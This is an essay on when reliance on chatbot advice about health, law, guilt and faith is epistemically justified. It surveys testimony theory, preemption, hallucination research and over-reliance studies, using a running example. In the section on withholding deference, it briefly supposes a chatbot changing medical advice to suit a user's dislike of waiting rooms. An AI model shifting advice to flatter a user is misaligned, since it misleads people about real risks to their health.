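# When it is justified to rely on AI advice in medicine, law, therapy and religion

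## Testimony, deference and the four kinds of advice

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are built on large language models (LLMs), for advice that used to come from doctors, lawyers, therapists and clergy, and many act on the reply without checking it. Whether they are justified is partly a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief. It is also an empirical question, since it depends on how often chatbots are right and how well people notice chatbots' errors.

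Suppose Joan asks a chatbot four questions in the same month. She has a sudden, severe headache and asks whether she needs to go to hospital. Her landlord has sent an eviction notice, and she asks how long she has to answer it. She thinks she could have prevented the death of someone close to her, and she asks whether her guilt is deserved. She also asks whether her religion forbids a choice she is considering.

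Either something dangerous is going on in Joan's head or it isn't, and a hospital can usually find out. But the advice has to come before the finding, so it should also be judged by whether the risk was high enough to go to the hospital, given what Joan could describe. If it was, "go now" was good advice and "wait until morning" was bad advice, even if the scan finds nothing dangerous.

An answer about Joan's eviction deadline is right if it matches the law in force where she lives, for the kind of notice she received and the day she received it. A lawyer could point to the provision that sets the deadline. A nearly right answer is of little use, because she could lose the flat by relying on a deadline that applies in a neighbouring jurisdiction or that applied last year.

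The question of Joan's guilt is harder. It depends partly on facts, such as what she knew at the time and whether anything she could have done would have changed the outcome. The rest is a moral question that a scan or a statute can't settle. Joan may also want relief more than a verdict, and a reply can bring relief without being true.

Joan's question about her faith has a right answer relative to a tradition, with its texts, past rulings and recognised interpreters. A chatbot could accurately report what most scholars of that tradition have written and still not settle her question, if the tradition reserves the judgment for someone who knows her circumstances.

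### Testimony, warrant and defeaters

In each case Joan comes to believe something because she was told it. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony. Robin K. Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, applies the word to any act of telling, spoken or written, and gives the example of people who know their birthdays because their parents told them.

Whether a chatbot's reply counts as testimony is disputed, and the answer depends largely on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives several. C. A. J. Coady requires, among other things, that the speaker offer the statement as evidence and have the competence or credentials to make it. Peter Graham requires the speaker to intend the audience to believe in that competence, which seems too much to require of software. Jennifer Lackey allows a sense of the word that requires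 only that the hearer reasonably take a communication to convey information, and a chatbot comes much closer to meeting that condition. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) argues that chatbots do not give testimony, because testimony makes sense only within human social norms. A doctor who misses a common disease deserves blame, but a faulty speedometer does not, and the paper likens the chatbot to the speedometer, even though its audience may treat its output as testimony. Whichever view is right, Joan still has to decide whether to believe what is on the screen.

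A person's reliance on advice is warranted if she has good enough grounds for relying on the source, whether or not the answer turns out to be true. Suppose a tenant asks an experienced tenancy lawyer when a deadline falls, and the lawyer, for once, misreads the calendar. Her reliance was warranted even though the answer was wrong. Suppose instead she takes the date from a chatbot that usually gets such dates wrong, and she has no reason to think it is reliable. If the date happens to be correct, she was lucky, but her reliance was still unwarranted.

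Deference is narrower than reliance. It means believing or doing something because a source says so, without judging the matter oneself. Joan could rely on a chatbot to draw up questions for a lawyer without deferring to it about anything.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer actually has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts she ought to have given her evidence. If Joan has seen the chatbot give two different deadlines for the same notice but doesn't doubt its answers, she still has a normative defeater.

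### Evidence first, or trust by default?

How much does Joan need to know about the chatbot before she may believe it? Philosophers have argued over the same question about human speakers since the eighteenth century. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most of them, on both sides, agree that people gain knowledge from what others tell them. They disagree about the conditions. Even David Hume, whose work inspired the stricter side, called reasoning from testimony "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than any other.

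Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing testimony only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable and no undefeated defeater, meaning no outstanding reason against believing the claim. The positive reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. The view is called reductionism because it reduces justification by testimony to perception, memory and inference. For example, Joan hears a claim, remembers that such claims have tended to be right, and infers that this one is probably right too. Reductionists worry about gullibility, and argue that without the demand for positive reasons, a person could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger she had no particular cause to doubt.

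Coady attacked the sweeping form of this position, which asks for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. To confirm that Alice told the truth I may need Bill's word, and to confirm Bill's I may need Carly's, so the checking runs in a circle or never ends. No one has the time to verify enough history, medicine and biology first-hand, either. Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, added that the reliability of testimony varies by subject. People speak very accurately about their own taste in music and much less accurately about politics. The local form of reductionism therefore asks only for evidence about this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. Critics think even that is too much to ask. A three-year-old has no record of how reliable her parents have been. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, yet seems entitled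 to follow the directions.

Non-reductionists, such as Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Coady in the twentieth, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has an undefeated defeater, meaning a reason for doubt that has not been answered. Reid defended this view by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Lackey objects by imagining aliens who drop a notebook written in what appears to be English. It seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no good reason to believe the report, even though she has no defeater.

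The notebook is uncomfortably similar to Joan's case. Reid's argument covers creatures with a natural disposition to honesty, so a non-reductionist who wants to extend default trust to chatbots needs some other ground. The obvious candidate is a good track record, which is what reductionists already require. Many people also know that chatbots make things up, and this arguably gives them a standing defeater that only evidence about the system's reliability can remove. Reductionists and non-reductionists therefore require much the same evidence before trusting a chatbot, though they still differ over parents and passers-by.

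Joan may have some of that evidence, perhaps from months of using the chatbot with good results. But Fricker's point about music and politics applies here, because a good record on recipes is little evidence of reliability on eviction law. Researchers could compile a record for her by checking the chatbot's answers about headaches against diagnoses and its answers about deadlines against statutes. It is much less clear what they would check its answers about guilt against.

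### How a chatbot can be fluent and wrong

An LLM composes its reply a word or piece of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns to do this in a first stage of training on an enormous body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that this stage favours plausibility over correctness, and that the resulting errors follow a pattern. The model learns spelling and grammar because they recur constantly, and it rarely gets a country's capital wrong. When a fact appears only once, the model has no pattern to learn, but it tends to finish the sentence anyway. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this training should make up at least a fifth of the birthdays people ask it for. Later training reduces these fabrications,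 which researchers call hallucinations. But most of the tests on which developers compete give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score than abstaining. Readers can't spot the errors from a reply's fluency, because the model has learned to write fluently whether or not it has learned the facts.

How much of this remains depends heavily on the model. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields that include health and law. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get fully right. So when Argon didn't get a question fully right, it nearly always declined to answer or gave only part of an answer. Recalling facts and admitting ignorance are separate abilities,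 and Joan can't tell from her chatbot's prose which of them it has.

Her four questions probably fall at different points on this scale. A great many texts give advice about sudden severe headaches, but few give the deadline for one type of notice in one jurisdiction, and some of those may give a superseded version of the rule. A chatbot that searches the web can look up the rule, which helps, but it can still err. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, states that its analysis of errors also applies to models that reason and search.

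### Counting misplaced trust

Trust is miscalibrated when it does not rise and fall with the reliability of the source. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines two errors, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

| | Right answers (80) | Wrong answers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 15 |
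| User rejects | 4 | 5 |

Her under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Her over-reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

The left-hand column shows that she accepts 95% of right answers. This measures how willing she is to accept answers, not whether she can tell good ones from bad, and a user who accepts everything would score 100%. She accepts 75% of wrong answers, which is a small drop for a difference that matters so much. If she kept the same habits with a worse chatbot, one that is right 40 times in 100, she would accept 38 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and her score in the left-hand column would still be 95%.

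A user who knows a chatbot's overall accuracy still needs to be able to tell which answers to doubt. If she has read that it is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 of 100 answers at random, she will on average accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats appropriate reliance as both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, though researchers have often measured the two separately. Accuracy percentages also count all mistakes equally, whether the mistake is a film's release date or advice to wait until morning before seeking care.

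Real users resemble the imaginary one. Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let 238 of them consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), right answers raised accuracy to 25 percentage points above that of people working alone, and wrong ones lowered it to 15 points below. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, although about half of its answers were wrong.

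These were puzzles that participants could in principle work out, and the planted errors were ones that people often make unaided. Some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have gone wrong without it, and the simple count cannot distinguish them from people whom the chatbot misled. Raees and Papangelis also describe an alternative measure, which uses only cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's, and records who then switched and whether they should have. Twenty of the 22 experiments had people answer first. That works for puzzles, but Joan asked about her eviction deadline because she had no answer of her own. Asking her how far she trusts the chatbot would not help either, since ratings of trust and confidence do not reliably show whether someone's reliance was appropriate.

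### Four views of warranted reliance

Suppose Joan knew that her chatbot had an excellent record on every matter where anyone can keep one. Would that be enough to justify relying on its advice?

On one view, Joan should accept the chatbot's answer if it is right more often than she would be using her own judgment. On the strictest version of this view, the answer replaces her own reasons instead of being added to them, which philosophers call preemption. On a second view, the answer is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, that Joan should weigh with everything else she knows. A third view is that a trustworthy source must be accountable to the person relying on it. This idea has roots in the assurance view, on which testimony gives a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. On the fourth view, there are some questions, including her guilt and perhaps her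 faith, that Joan should not settle by deferring to anybody, however good their record.

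## The view that a superior track record is enough

The simplest reason to follow someone's advice is that they are right more often than you are. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, used this idea to explain political authority, and illustrated it with the decision whether to sell some shares. Suppose all you know about a financial expert is that she makes such decisions better than you do. To do as well as she does, you have to let her judgment replace yours. If you treat her opinion as only one consideration among several, you will sometimes overrule her, and whenever you do, you will be relying on a judgment that is wrong more often than hers.

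In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) applies the argument to beliefs as well as decisions and uses it to defend preemption, in which an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. Zagzebski argues that a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. In a passage quoted in Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Zagzebski writes that treating the authority's belief as just one reason among others "will worsen my track record in getting the truth".

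### A hundred questions

Suppose Joan and her chatbot each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot gets 90 right and Joan gets 70. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to miss the questions it misses than the others.

| | Joan right | Joan wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 63 | 27 |
| Chatbot wrong | 7 | 3 |

Joan and the chatbot disagree on 34 questions, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those. If Joan settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, she could expect to get 17 right and finish with 80 right answers. If she deferred every time, she would finish with 90. More generally, if she keeps her own answer in a fraction *f* of the disagreements, chosen without any sign of who is right, she can expect 90 − 20*f* right answers, so her expected score is highest when she always defers.

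She could beat 90 if she could tell in which disagreements she was right. But overruling the chatbot helps only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules it, and she is right in only about a fifth of the disagreements overall. A strong feeling that the chatbot is wrong may not improve those odds much. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* illustrates this with the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is hidden behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from one in three to two in three, but about 85% of people stay with their first choice because the two remaining doors seem equally good.

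Keren agrees with Zagzebski that authorities can preempt a person's own reasons, but thinks the example of the shares doesn't show it. An investor who can't decide whether to sell has in effect decided not to, whereas someone who can't decide what to believe can suspend judgment. If Joan suspended judgment in all 34 disagreements, she would have 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, instead of 90 and 10. Which is better depends on how bad it is to believe something false. If a true belief counts as +1, no belief as 0 and a false belief as −*c*, suspending judgment scores higher if *c* is greater than 27/7, or about 3.9.

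That result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose Joan gets every question wrong that the chatbot gets wrong, perhaps because both repeat the same popular misconceptions. They would disagree on only 20 questions, and the chatbot would be right on all of them. If she suspended judgment on those questions, she would give up 20 true beliefs and avoid no false ones.

Joan can't suspend judgment about the hospital for long, because staying at home is itself a choice. She is in much the same position as the investor. But Raz's argument also depends on the two possible mistakes being about equally bad, as Keren points out, and here they aren't. Suppose Joan fears that her headache is dangerous, the chatbot advises waiting until morning, and the odds are those in the table. There is still a 7 in 34 chance, or about 21%, that she is right. That is easily enough reason to go to hospital,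 even if she accepts that the chatbot is probably right.

A source can also be more reliable than the person who asks and still be unreliable. Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a second-year student who is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al isn't justified in believing Sue just because his other options are worse. Zagzebski concedes the point, so the view must also require the source to be reliable, not just more reliable than the user.

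### Justified belief from an opaque machine

The argument from track record does not require the better source to be human. An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than you to get the truth on some subject and can help you get it. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, the book in which Zagzebski sets out her theory, even thermometers and GPS systems can be authorities in her sense. Some philosophers also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which might exclude chatbots. The philosopher Rico Hauswald, who has considered whether AI systems can be artificial epistemic authorities, focuses instead on whether the source is better placed to provide reliable knowledge. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, places him among those who revise existing concepts to suit AI or invent new ones.

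In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that if AI systems already seem to function as authorities, that is a reason to drop definitions of authority that require beliefs. Lange then defines AI preemptionism as the view that when a user recognises an AI system as an epistemic authority in some domain, she should treat its output as a reason that "replaces, rather than merely adds to" her independent reasons for or against the claim. Lange rejects this view, but first explains why it might be more attractive for AI than for people. Some AI systems are more accurate than human experts in narrow domains, and AI systems don't get tired or have a career or income to protect. The last advantage is doubtful for a commercial chatbot, since its developer has an income to protect.

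One worry about this view is that nobody can follow how the AI system reached its answer. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) discusses the same worry about computer simulations, which can involve far more steps than any human could check. If justification required checking them, scientists could not justifiably believe the results. Durán and Formanek respond by adapting Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher can justifiably believe the output of a reliable simulation without being able to trace how the computer produced it.

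Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have grounds for calling it reliable, and they discuss four. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also test whether models built in different ways agree, look at how similar techniques have succeeded or failed in the past, and draw on expert judgment. In one of the paper's examples, two very different models of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely about when it would peak, but one predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be affected, so their agreement is better evidence about the timing of the epidemic than about its size.

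Some of the methods for checking computer simulations also work for chatbots. Comparing a chatbot's answers with diagnoses or statutes is much like comparing a simulation's results with measurements. A user could put the same question to several chatbots, but if their developers trained them on much of the same text, they may agree because they share an error. Programmers can also check a simulation against the equations it is meant to solve, but there are no such equations for good legal advice.

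### Which track record applies?

A high score can mislead even when it was measured honestly. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. The network sorted about 95% of over 1,850 photos correctly. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two original sets of photos. Durán still argues that the network's output wouldn't justify believing that a person is a criminal, since facial traits alone are no grounds for that belief. Developers can also raise an accuracy figure through their choice of data and settings. For Durán, reliability is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and the evidence for it includes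 test scores, the methods used to build the system, and scrutiny by the relevant scientific community.

A defender of track records could reply that the network had a good record of sorting those photos but no record of telling whether a stranger had committed a crime. That seems right, but it means Joan has to know which questions a record covers before she can use it.

Her question about the eviction deadline belongs to many classes, such as questions about law, about housing law, and about one kind of notice in one jurisdiction. The chatbot's accuracy may differ between them. Suppose that 80 of the 100 questions in the earlier example concern widely discussed rules and 20 concern local ones. The chatbot gets 78 of the first group and 12 of the second right, so its total is still 90. This time the user is a volunteer at a local housing charity who gets 56 and 14 right, so her total is still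 70. If she defers on every question, she gets 90 right. If she defers only on the widely discussed rules, she gets 92, because she is more accurate than the chatbot on local rules, which its overall score doesn't show.

Joan cannot always rely on the narrowest class of questions, because the evidence soon runs out. Suppose a tester finds ten questions about exactly her kind of notice and the chatbot gets all ten right. A chatbot that is right only 74% of the time on such questions would get all ten right in about one such test in twenty. If she narrows the class to her exact circumstances, it may contain no earlier cases. At some point she has to judge whether her question is similar enough to the tested ones.

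People make this judgment about human experts all the time, and it usually works because certain human abilities tend to go together. A lawyer who can explain a difficult appeal can presumably also count the days until a deadline. LLMs' abilities are less even. Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination explains part of the reason: a model may have learned one deadline from thousands of texts and seen another only once. Questions about the two deadlines could look almost identical to Joan. Lange also cites a 2023 finding by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that models' answers to multiple-choice questions could depend on the order of the options. Those models are long outdated, and newer ones may be much more consistent. Still, an average score doesn't show whether the errors are spread across the subject or concentrated in the part Joan is asking about.

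The record may also be out of date. Goldman's espresso drinker can expect a good cup tomorrow if she still has the same machine, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and a legislature can change the law while the model stays the same. A model's score may also overstate how well its users do, because tests usually supply complete, well-written questions. Joan has to write her own and may leave out the date on the notice.

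The question about guilt raises a more basic difficulty, because a track record requires someone to mark the answers. To mark a chatbot's verdict on whether Joan deserves blame, testers would have to settle the moral question themselves or count agreement with most people as correct. A reliabilist can say that Joan would be justified in deferring if the chatbot had a good record on such questions. Without that record, this view gives her no reason to defer on guilt, even if the chatbot has an excellent record on headaches and deadlines.

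### Accuracy without understanding

Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that accuracy doesn't make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's intellectual abilities. On their account, expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But a person who uses an AI system successfully can form a hybrid agent with it that is both an expert and an authority, and this hybrid is what deserves people's trust. According to *New Publication*, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's announcement of the paper, the paper concludes that AI systems on their own can hold only weak authority, in certain contexts.

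If that is right, Joan would do better to ask a doctor who uses AI well than to ask the chatbot directly. A reliabilist could accept that the chatbot understands nothing but deny that this matters. Grundmann, for example, defines an expert relative to a layperson as someone who judges the subject more reliably, using the subject's own methods and the relevant information. A thermometer can likewise be accurate without understanding heat. If two sources were equally accurate on every kind of question Joan might ask, and only one understood the subject, it is hard to see why she would be more likely to get the truth from that one.

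But Joan doesn't know that they are equally accurate on every kind of question. Human experts rely on their understanding most when they face a case unlike any they have seen before. A manufacturer can test a thermometer over its whole range, but people can ask a chatbot anything. If the chatbot lacks understanding, its performance on tested questions may be a poorer guide to its performance on untested ones, which is a reason to test it more widely before deferring to it. The hybrid also has a weakness, because the human half has to notice errors, which the people in Shaw and Nave's experiment usually failed to do.

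### What Joan would give up

Lange's own objections concern what happens to people who let an AI system's verdict replace their reasons. Lange worries about uncritical deference because no authority considers everything, and the user may know something the system missed. If the system nearly always performs well, the user may assume it has already considered her reasons, and she can't inspect its reasoning to check.

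Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a narrower kind of preemption that avoids much of this problem. Hexsel reconstructs their argument in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Suppose a layperson learns that an expert is 80% confident of some claim. The expert is better at gathering and weighing evidence, and has already considered whatever evidence the layperson has. If the layperson counts that evidence again, her confidence will move at least slightly away from 80%, to a figure she has reason to think is less accurate. That would be irrational, so she should leave the evidence out. Jennifer Lackey replies that the layperson could keep her evidence and give the expert's opinion enough weight to end up at 80%. Hexsel answers that if the evidence had any weight, it would shift the figure a little.

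The argument applies only to evidence that belongs to the expert's subject, and only if the layperson has no reason to think that the expert overlooked it. Grundmann adds that it doesn't apply if she has reason to think that the evidence allows several equally rational answers. These limits matter a great deal with chatbots. Joan's chatbot has no information about her headache except what she has told it. If she later remembers that she hit her head that morning, its advice won't have taken this into account, and preemption gives her no reason to ignore the injury. She can add it to the conversation and ask again, or go to hospital.

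Grundmann considers an example of absurd advice, in which a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of the patient's life. On this view, the patient can't reject the prescription using her own amateur medical knowledge, because the doctor's judgment has preempted hers. But she can reason that she would have heard about it if doctors prescribed such doses, so other doctors probably disagree. Grundmann admits that a patient in an isolated community who lacked this information might be rational to believe the doctor, although the high stakes could be a reason to ask another doctor first. Many people would reject the theory rather than accept that believing the doctor could be rational.

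Entrenchment is the danger that someone who has learned to trust a bad authority will never stop trusting it. Lange takes this objection from Lackey and argues that AI makes it worse, because AI systems can also shape what their users see and read. Lange adds that AI systems show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that people use to recognise a failing expert. This claim is too strong for current chatbots, some of which decline to answer many questions they would otherwise get wrong.

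Preemptionists answer that people can still use evidence from outside the authority's subject, such as signs that the authority contradicts itself or that other experts disagree with it. Grundmann again accepts an awkward consequence: if a trusted pastor tells an isolated community with no access to other views that women are morally inferior to men, its members may be rational to believe him even though he is wrong. Joan is much better off because she has many other sources, but she loses some of that advantage if she relies on the same chatbot to tell her what other experts think.

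Lackey also describes experts who abuse their authority, such as a gynaecologist who assaults patients and assures them that the procedure is standard. Hexsel says the patient need not believe him, because preemption applies only if the layperson has found out what the expert really believes, and this doctor is lying. If the same condition applies to chatbots, Joan would need some reason to think that the chatbot's reply reflects the best answer it could give and has not been shaped to please her.

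Lange's remaining objection is that users lose their own grounds for belief. A doctor who defers to a diagnostic system gives up her medical reasoning and may get only a verdict in return, without reasons. Dormandy makes a related point against Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority* (2017), arguing that a person who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't base it on them forfeits justification. Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption looks especially odd when the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons.

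Grundmann replies that the layperson can still use her own reasons to try to understand the answer, though she shouldn't use them to decide whether it is true. A student can accept her teacher's answer and then try to work it out for herself. Once her own attempts regularly match the teacher's answers, she has become an expert and can rely on her own reasoning. Even when the layperson already agrees with the expert, Grundmann thinks she is safer relying on the expert, because she may have been right by accident.

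This reply works fairly well for Joan's deadline. She had no grounds of her own to lose, and she can ask the chatbot which provision sets the deadline and then look it up. The reply works less well for the doctor, who may have noticed something about the patient that nobody entered into the system. If she stops using her own judgment, she may also lose the skill she needs to catch the system's mistakes. Lange therefore prefers to treat an AI system's output as a strong reason that the doctor weighs alongside her own reasons.

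## The view that an AI answer is one piece of evidence among others

On the total-evidence view, a person should treat an authority's verdict as a strong reason and weigh it with all her other reasons. If Joan's chatbot has a good record on headaches, its answer should influence her more than a neighbour's would, but she should still take into account what she knows about her own headache.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends this view partly by attacking the argument from track record. Zagzebski supports that argument with experiments in which subjects predict the next flash of a light that is green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time. Zagzebski concludes that we should follow a better source every time. Lackey replies that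 people could do as well as the rats without setting aside any of their own reasons, if they gave the source so much weight that it always outweighed those reasons. They could do even better by following the source except when they knew it was wrong.

Lackey also asks what a believer in preemption should do when two authorities disagree. If each verdict replaces all the believer's other reasons, none are left for choosing between the two. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey concludes that nobody should ever believe preemptively. Christoph Jäger is more moderate. In the handbook article *Epistemic Authority*, he accepts that preemption may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about a subject but knows that the authority is highly reliable.

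Jäger mainly worries that a layperson may have good reasons that the authority lacks. The philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet by one route. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Constantin and Grundmann reply that a claim no longer belongs to the authority's subject when a layperson can check it as well as the authority can. For example, anyone can see whether a comet that an astronomer predicted is visible. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then lose authority over the question even if the comet appeared on time.

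Dormandy argues that when Joan already agrees with the authority, the authority's verdict and a good reason of her own can together support her belief better than the verdict alone. Preemptionists object that she may be counting the same reason twice. Jäger answers that "the authority relies on this reason" is a different reason from the reason itself, which is true but doesn't show how much the extra reason adds. A chatbot's answer already reflects the symptoms Joan described, so if she counts them again as separate evidence, she will probably be overconfident.

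### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange adapts the total-evidence view to AI. Lange argues that a user should defer by default to an AI system she recognises as an authority, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four cases.

One case is a question outside the domain in which the system was validated. If testers checked only whether the chatbot could name the most likely cause of a set of symptoms, its score isn't evidence that it can judge how urgently Joan needs help. Even if the most likely cause of her headache is harmless, a hospital visit could still be worthwhile.

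Joan should also hesitate to rely on the chatbot if she sees signs of bias or recurring error. Suppose it first told her to go to hospital, but changed its advice when she mentioned that she hates waiting rooms. Her condition hasn't changed, so she has reason to suspect that the new advice reflects her preference.

Joan also shouldn't simply defer to the chatbot when a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees with it, for example if a nurse on a telephone helpline tells her to go now. Lange's rule doesn't determine whom she should believe instead, but the harm that could follow if she wrongly waits gives her a good reason to go.

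In the last case, Joan knows something the system probably didn't take into account. Perhaps she forgot to mention that her vision blurred when the pain began.

If none of these cases applies, Joan defers, as a preemptionist would tell her to, so the two views differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. Lange also thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to notice when something is wrong. Narrow systems for reading medical images come closest. Someone using a general chatbot may therefore have no duty to defer, and would have to decide how much weight its answer deserves.

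The fourth case is the hardest to apply. Joan nearly always knows something she hasn't typed into the chatbot, such as what she had for lunch. If any such fact allowed her to overrule the chatbot, she would hardly ever defer to it.

### How good a reason must be

In the earlier example of 100 questions, Joan and the chatbot disagreed 34 times, and she was right in 7 of those disagreements. Before she considers any further reason, the odds that she is right in a disagreement are therefore 7 to 27. By Bayes' theorem, a private reason changes these odds as follows:

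odds that Joan is right = (7/27) × (chance of having the reason if she is right ÷ chance of having it if the chatbot is right)

She should side with herself only if she is more likely to be right than the chatbot. For that, the reason must be more than 27/7 (about 3.9) times as likely to be present when she is right as when the chatbot is right.

Suppose Joan sometimes looks up the official rule and it seems to contradict the chatbot. This happens in 5 of the 7 disagreements in which she is right. It also happens in 3 of the 27 in which the chatbot is right, because she sometimes misreads a rule. Suppose also that in 6 of the 7 and 18 of the 27, she feels strongly that she is right.

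| Joan's reason | Present when she is right | Present when the chatbot is right | Ratio | Her score if she overrides on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official rule seems to contradict the chatbot | 5 of 7 | 3 of 27 | 6.4 | 92 |
| She feels sure | 6 of 7 | 18 of 27 | 1.3 | 78 |

She would score 90 by always deferring to the chatbot. The official rule passes the test and gains her two right answers, while the feeling fails it and loses her twelve. The feeling is still some evidence, since she has it slightly more often when she is right, but it is too weak to outweigh the chatbot's better record.

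Lackey suggests that people could do better than the rats by following an authority except when they are certain it is wrong. That works for people whose certainty passes the test, but not for people like the contestants in the Monty Hall puzzle, most of whom stick with the worse choice.

Joan can use the threshold of 3.9 to decide what to believe, but to decide what to do, she also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that missing a dangerous headache is ten times as bad as a wasted trip to hospital, and that the odds of 7 to 27 apply whichever way she and the chatbot disagree. If the chatbot's answer is "wait" and she thinks the headache is dangerous, the threshold for going falls to about 0.39, which is below 1, so she should go even without a further reason. If the answer is "go" and she thinks she is fine, the threshold for staying at home rises to about 39, and little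 that she knows about her own headache is likely to be that strong a reason.

Joan won't have a table of her past disagreements, so she will have to estimate these ratios. It can help to ask whether the chatbot would probably have answered differently if she had told it what she knows. Mentioning her blurred vision might well have changed the answer, though mentioning her lunch probably wouldn't have.

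### Choosing between experts

When the nurse and the chatbot disagree, Joan faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asks how someone who can't judge a subject herself could be justified in trusting one expert over another. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings by people qualified to assess them (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

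A novice can't check most of the claims in an expert's argument, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. A quick, smooth reply is much weaker evidence, because a skilled debater can produce one without knowing more.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, counting them adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Goldman gives a proof of a more general point, that a second opinion agreeing with the first adds evidence only if agreement is more likely when the first is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a second chatbot agrees with 81 of the 90 right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 81 to 9, or 9 to 1,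 the same as for the first chatbot alone. If the second chatbot agreed with only 3 of the 10 wrong answers, the odds would rise to 27 to 1. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not generally true and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, Joan would be unwise to treat three chatbots as three independent doctors without knowing how often they make the same mistakes.

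Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice in 2000 couldn't say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day could check an astronomer's prediction. Joan may likewise find out next week whether her headache was dangerous, although one case is a very short track record. She can't check a verdict on her guilt by waiting.

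*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling a dispute between experts by assessing the issue themselves, but doubts that judging the experts' reliability instead will give novices better justified beliefs.

### Do the usual tests work on chatbots?

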